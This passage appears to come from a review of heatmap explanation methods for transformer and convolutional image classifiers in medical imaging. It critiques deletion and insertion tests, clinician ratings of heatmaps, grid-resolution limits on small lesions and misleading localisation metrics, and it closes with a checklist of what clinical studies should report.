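|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.60 | 0.44 | −0.16 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.02 |
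| DeiT | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.06 |
| DINO | 0.27 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.21 |
| Swin | 0.82 | 0.52 | −0.30 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.04 |

DINO with Grad-CAM was the best pairing on both datasets. Swin had the worst deletion score on both. All three flat models have the same 14 by 14 grid, but their results on the cell images range from very good to worse than chance, so the grid can't explain the difference.

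As in the wafer study, a difference near zero suggests an uninformative ranking, but this is only a rough guide because Barekatain and Glocker don't specify the fill for removed pixels. Even so, Swin's −0.30 is striking because it suggests that the model kept its prediction longer when the brightest pixels were removed first than when the dimmest were.

Swin's pooled readout should make Grad-CAM exact on its last map, but Barekatain and Glocker don't name the layer they used or explain how they rebuilt the grid from Swin's tokens. A mistake there could ruin the heatmaps. The heatmaps may also have been correct, with attention having moved the evidence away from the cell, as may have happened on the wafer maps. The published scores don't show which explanation is right.

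The second method was gradient attention rollout, which weights the attention matrices by class gradients before multiplying them. Grad-CAM beat it in every comparison only on DeiT and DINO, although Barekatain and Glocker conclude that Grad-CAM was better on every architecture. On the cell pictures, rollout beat Grad-CAM on Swin in both tests, scoring 0.60 for deletion and 0.56 for insertion. Rollout also had the better deletion score on ViT-B/16 in both datasets.

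Rollout was hardly informative on any model, with differences between −0.07 and 0.09. The Swin figures are especially hard to interpret because Barekatain and Glocker don't describe how they adapted rollout to that model.

They also used heatmaps to explain errors. DINO misclassified a monocyte as an immature granulocyte, and the heatmap was bright around the nucleus. They suggest the model misread the nucleus's shape and granularity. The heatmap only partly supports this explanation, because it can show that the nucleus mattered but not whether the model responded to its shape, texture or colour.

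### Ophthalmologists rate heatmaps on Swin

In *Clinician-Centered Evaluation Framework for Explainable AI Heatmaps in OCT-Based Retinal Disease Classification*, Maliagkani, Georgalas and colleagues (2026) asked eye doctors what they thought of the heatmaps. The researchers trained SwinV2, a revised version of Swin, to recognise five retinal diseases and normal retinas in optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, which show the retina in cross-section. The model correctly classified 91.8% of 306 scans from a clinic that had supplied no training data.

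In the first round, one ophthalmologist and one AI specialist from the research team each rated 100 heatmaps per method from 0 to 4. They gave lower scores to heatmaps that were diffuse or highlighted areas outside the retina. There were 12 methods and variants:

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| TRAST, version 1 | 3.32 |
| CGFM, weighted | 3.20 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 3.04 |
| CGFM, version 2 | 3.04 |
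| Self-attention | 2.76 |
| Grad-CAM | 2.57 |
| CGFM, version 1 | 2.57 |
| TRAST, version 2 | 2.33 |
| EL-GWAA, based on window attention | 2.29 |
| HiResCAM | 2.06 |
| Eigen-CAM | 1.32 |
| Score-CAM | 1.29 |

Grad-CAM tied for sixth and didn't reach the second round, in which 21 ophthalmologists rated how well the highlighted regions agreed with the model's diagnosis on ten scans. TRAST, the team's own method, averaged 2.49 out of 4, compared with 1.67 for Grad-CAM++ and 1.41 for CGFM, which combines Grad-CAM with token similarity. Scores of 3 or 4 made up 61% of TRAST's ratings and 24% of Grad-CAM++'s.

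The preference for TRAST shows that such ratings are weak evidence of how the model reached its diagnosis. TRAST compares each token with the average of all tokens and highlights the ones that differ most. It doesn't use the class score, so its heatmap for an image would be the same whichever diagnosis it was meant to explain. The ophthalmologists still rated its maps as agreeing best with the diagnosis, probably because the maps were smooth and stayed on the retina. Maliagkani and colleagues acknowledge that they measured plausibility, not faithfulness.

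The team probably didn't apply Grad-CAM to a suitable target, so the study is weak evidence that users dislike the method when it is applied to one. SwinV2's last map, which the model pools, would have been suitable. On that map, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM would have produced identical heatmaps, because both layers of the classifier come after the pooling. The ophthalmologist did give the two methods almost the same average rating, 2.26 and 2.24, but the AI specialist gave them 2.88 and 1.88. A full-point gap across 100 heatmaps is hard to explain if the two methods produced the same images.

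Maliagkani and colleagues selected the layer with an automatic search, which they say uses the last convolutional layer when the model has a clear convolutional map. In the timm library's version of SwinV2, the only convolution is the one that turns patches into tokens at the start. If the search picked that layer, the heatmaps came from a 64 by 64 grid, before any attention layers. This would fit the team's description of the Grad-CAM++ maps as sharp but dotted with irrelevant spots, which would be unusual for maps from SwinV2's final 8 by 8 grid. The ratings therefore don't settle whether heatmaps from a suitable layer would satisfy clinicians, but they show that choosing Swin doesn't guarantee useful Grad-CAM heatmaps.

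### A nodule smaller than a grid cell

*Explainable Disease Classification* (Alqutayfi, Almattar and colleagues, 2025) compared convolutional networks with three sizes of ViT at detecting diabetic retinopathy in retinal photographs, where the signs are small, and pneumonia in chest X-rays, where the affected areas are large. EfficientNet classified the retinal photographs best, and ViT-Large classified the X-rays best. Grad-CAM had difficulty highlighting small regions, particularly in diabetic retinopathy.

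The two tasks also differ in disease and type of image, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. But geometry alone is a reason to expect trouble with small lesions. In a 224-pixel image, a nodule 10 pixels wide and high fills 39% of one 16-pixel ViT-B/16 cell and 10% of one 32-pixel Swin cell.

Suppose Grad-CAM highlights only the grid cells that the nodule overlaps. That is one cell if the nodule is in the middle of it, or four equally bright cells if the nodule is at a corner where they meet. The table shows how much of the smoothly enlarged heatmap's intensity falls on the nodule.

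| Nodule's position | Swin | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Middle of a cell | 8.3% | 27.8% |
| Corner of four cells | 2.4% | 9.8% |
| Evenly bright heatmap, for comparison | 0.2% | 0.2% |

A score of 2.4% is about 12 times the chance level and the best that Swin's grid allows in that position, even though it looks like a failure. Anyone who compares the two models on small lesions without this calculation will conclude that Swin's heatmaps are worse.

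The Pointing Game is even harsher on small nodules. It counts a hit only if the heatmap's highest point falls on the nodule, and enlarging a heatmap by linear interpolation puts that point at the centre of a cell. A randomly placed small nodule covers a cell centre about 10% of the time on Swin and 39% on ViT-B/16, so even a heatmap that always picked the correct cell would usually miss on both models.

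Enlarging the input helps if the original scan has more detail. The 10-pixel nodule would fill a ViT-B/16 cell if the image were about 360 pixels wide, but the image would have to be about 720 pixels wide for the nodule to fill a Swin cell. Doctors could also mark a suspicious area for the model to classify separately, though the model would then lack the surrounding anatomy.

Cedro and Chlebus's three image sets show how much lesion size varies in practice:

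| Images | Average marked area | In 32-pixel cells | In 16-pixel cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung | 709 pixels | 0.7 | 2.8 |
| COVID-19 | 9,076 pixels | 8.9 | 35 |
| Pets | 14,885 pixels | 14.5 | 58 |

The pretrained ResNet-50, which has 32-pixel cells, beat chance by about half on the COVID-19 and pet images but by only about a fifth on collapsed lungs. The coarse grid can't fully explain the gap, because plain pixel gradients have no such grid and the best of them still put only 3.3% of the brightest pixels inside the collapsed-lung outlines. ViT-B/16's finer grid didn't help either. The models may have classified many of these patients from something outside the marked area, in which case a faithful heatmap should score badly.

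### Metrics that reward the wrong heatmap

In *Is our attention misplaced?* (2026), Zhu, Noseworthy and Doyle reached the opposite conclusion to Qiu and colleagues. They found that a ViT agreed better with radiologists' markings than ResNet-50 did, scoring 94.7% against 88.1% on chest X-rays and 97.0% against 94.9% on mammograms.

The ViT heatmaps came from attention rollout, while the ResNet-50 heatmaps came from covering parts of the image and recording the effect, so the two models differed in explanation method as well as architecture. Neither set of heatmaps was made with Grad-CAM.

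The metric is a larger problem. Zhu and colleagues turned each heatmap into a black-and-white mask and counted the pixels on which it matched the radiologists' mask, including background pixels that both had left black. Panboonyuen's localisation score has the opposite fault. It measures what share of the lesion the heatmap covers and ignores everything else that the heatmap covers. For a lesion that fills 3% of the image, the scores would be:

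| Highlighted area | Matching pixels | Lesion covered | Intersection over union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97% | 0% | 0% |
| Whole image | 3% | 100% | 3% |
| Lesion and a surrounding area three times its size | 91% | 100% | 25% |
| Half of the lesion | 98.5% | 50% | 50% |

A heatmap that highlights nothing scores higher on the first measure than one that highlights the whole lesion and some of its surroundings. The empty heatmap also scores 100% on healthy patients, whose masks are empty. The ViT's higher agreement may therefore mean only that its masks were smaller. A heatmap that highlights the whole image gets a perfect score on the second measure.

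### Pretraining

Pretraining can change a heatmap even when the architecture, target layer and metric stay the same. Cedro and Chlebus trained ResNet-50 once from scratch and once from ImageNet weights. With pretraining, the share of Grad-CAM's brightest pixels inside the marked region rose from 37.3% to 45.8% on pet images and from 22.9% to 26.6% on COVID-19 images. It stayed at 1.7% on images of collapsed lungs.

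Pretraining doesn't always raise scores. Cedro and Chlebus made 60 comparisons across all methods and both pairs of convolutional networks, and 30 showed a significant difference. Pretrained models scored higher in 15 of those, and models trained from scratch matched or beat them in the other 15.

A DenseNet-121 pretrained on chest X-rays had the best Grad-CAM localisation on the COVID-19 X-rays, at 34.9%. It was also the weakest classifier on that task, and its training hadn't converged, so a closer match between heatmaps and lesions doesn't require a better model.

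Pretraining may also explain some of the differences between transformers. DINO's advantage over ViT-B/16 in Barekatain and Glocker's study may come from its label-free pretraining, but the DINO model was also smaller. Zhu and colleagues trained their ViT to reconstruct hidden parts of medical images before training it to classify them, whereas their ResNet-50 used fixed features from ImageNet. Neither study isolates the effect of architecture.

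### What a clinical claim needs

Researchers use heatmaps to support several kinds of clinical claim, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The heatmap locates the disease | Outlines drawn by clinicians, with scores compared to chance |
| The model relied on the lesion | A test that removes the highlighted pixels, compared with a random order |
| Heatmaps help clinicians | Clinicians' decisions with and without the heatmaps |

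Evidence for one of the three claims doesn't establish the others. Qiu and colleagues' outlines can show where a heatmap falls but not whether the model used that area. The ophthalmologists' ratings don't establish any of the three claims, and Maliagkani and colleagues note that they didn't measure the effect on clinical decisions.

For any of these claims, readers also need to know the readout, the exact target layer and how the tokens became a grid, details that Wall and colleagues found missing from many papers. A medical study should also report:

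- **Lesion size in grid cells**, at the resolution the model receives, along with the best score that the grid allows.
- **Simple baselines on the same images**, including a blank heatmap, an evenly bright one and one that always highlights the centre.
- **Who drew the outlines**, and how far they agreed with one another. Zhu and colleagues point out that radiologists' markings vary, and that some of theirs were boxes that included healthy tissue.
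- **How the data were divided**, with all images from one patient kept in the same set.
- **When the researchers chose the layer.** If they tried several and kept the one with the best-looking maps, they need to test it on new images.
- **Results for wrong diagnoses**, separately from correct ones. A heatmap that highlights the lesion just as neatly when the model is wrong can't warn a doctor about the error.
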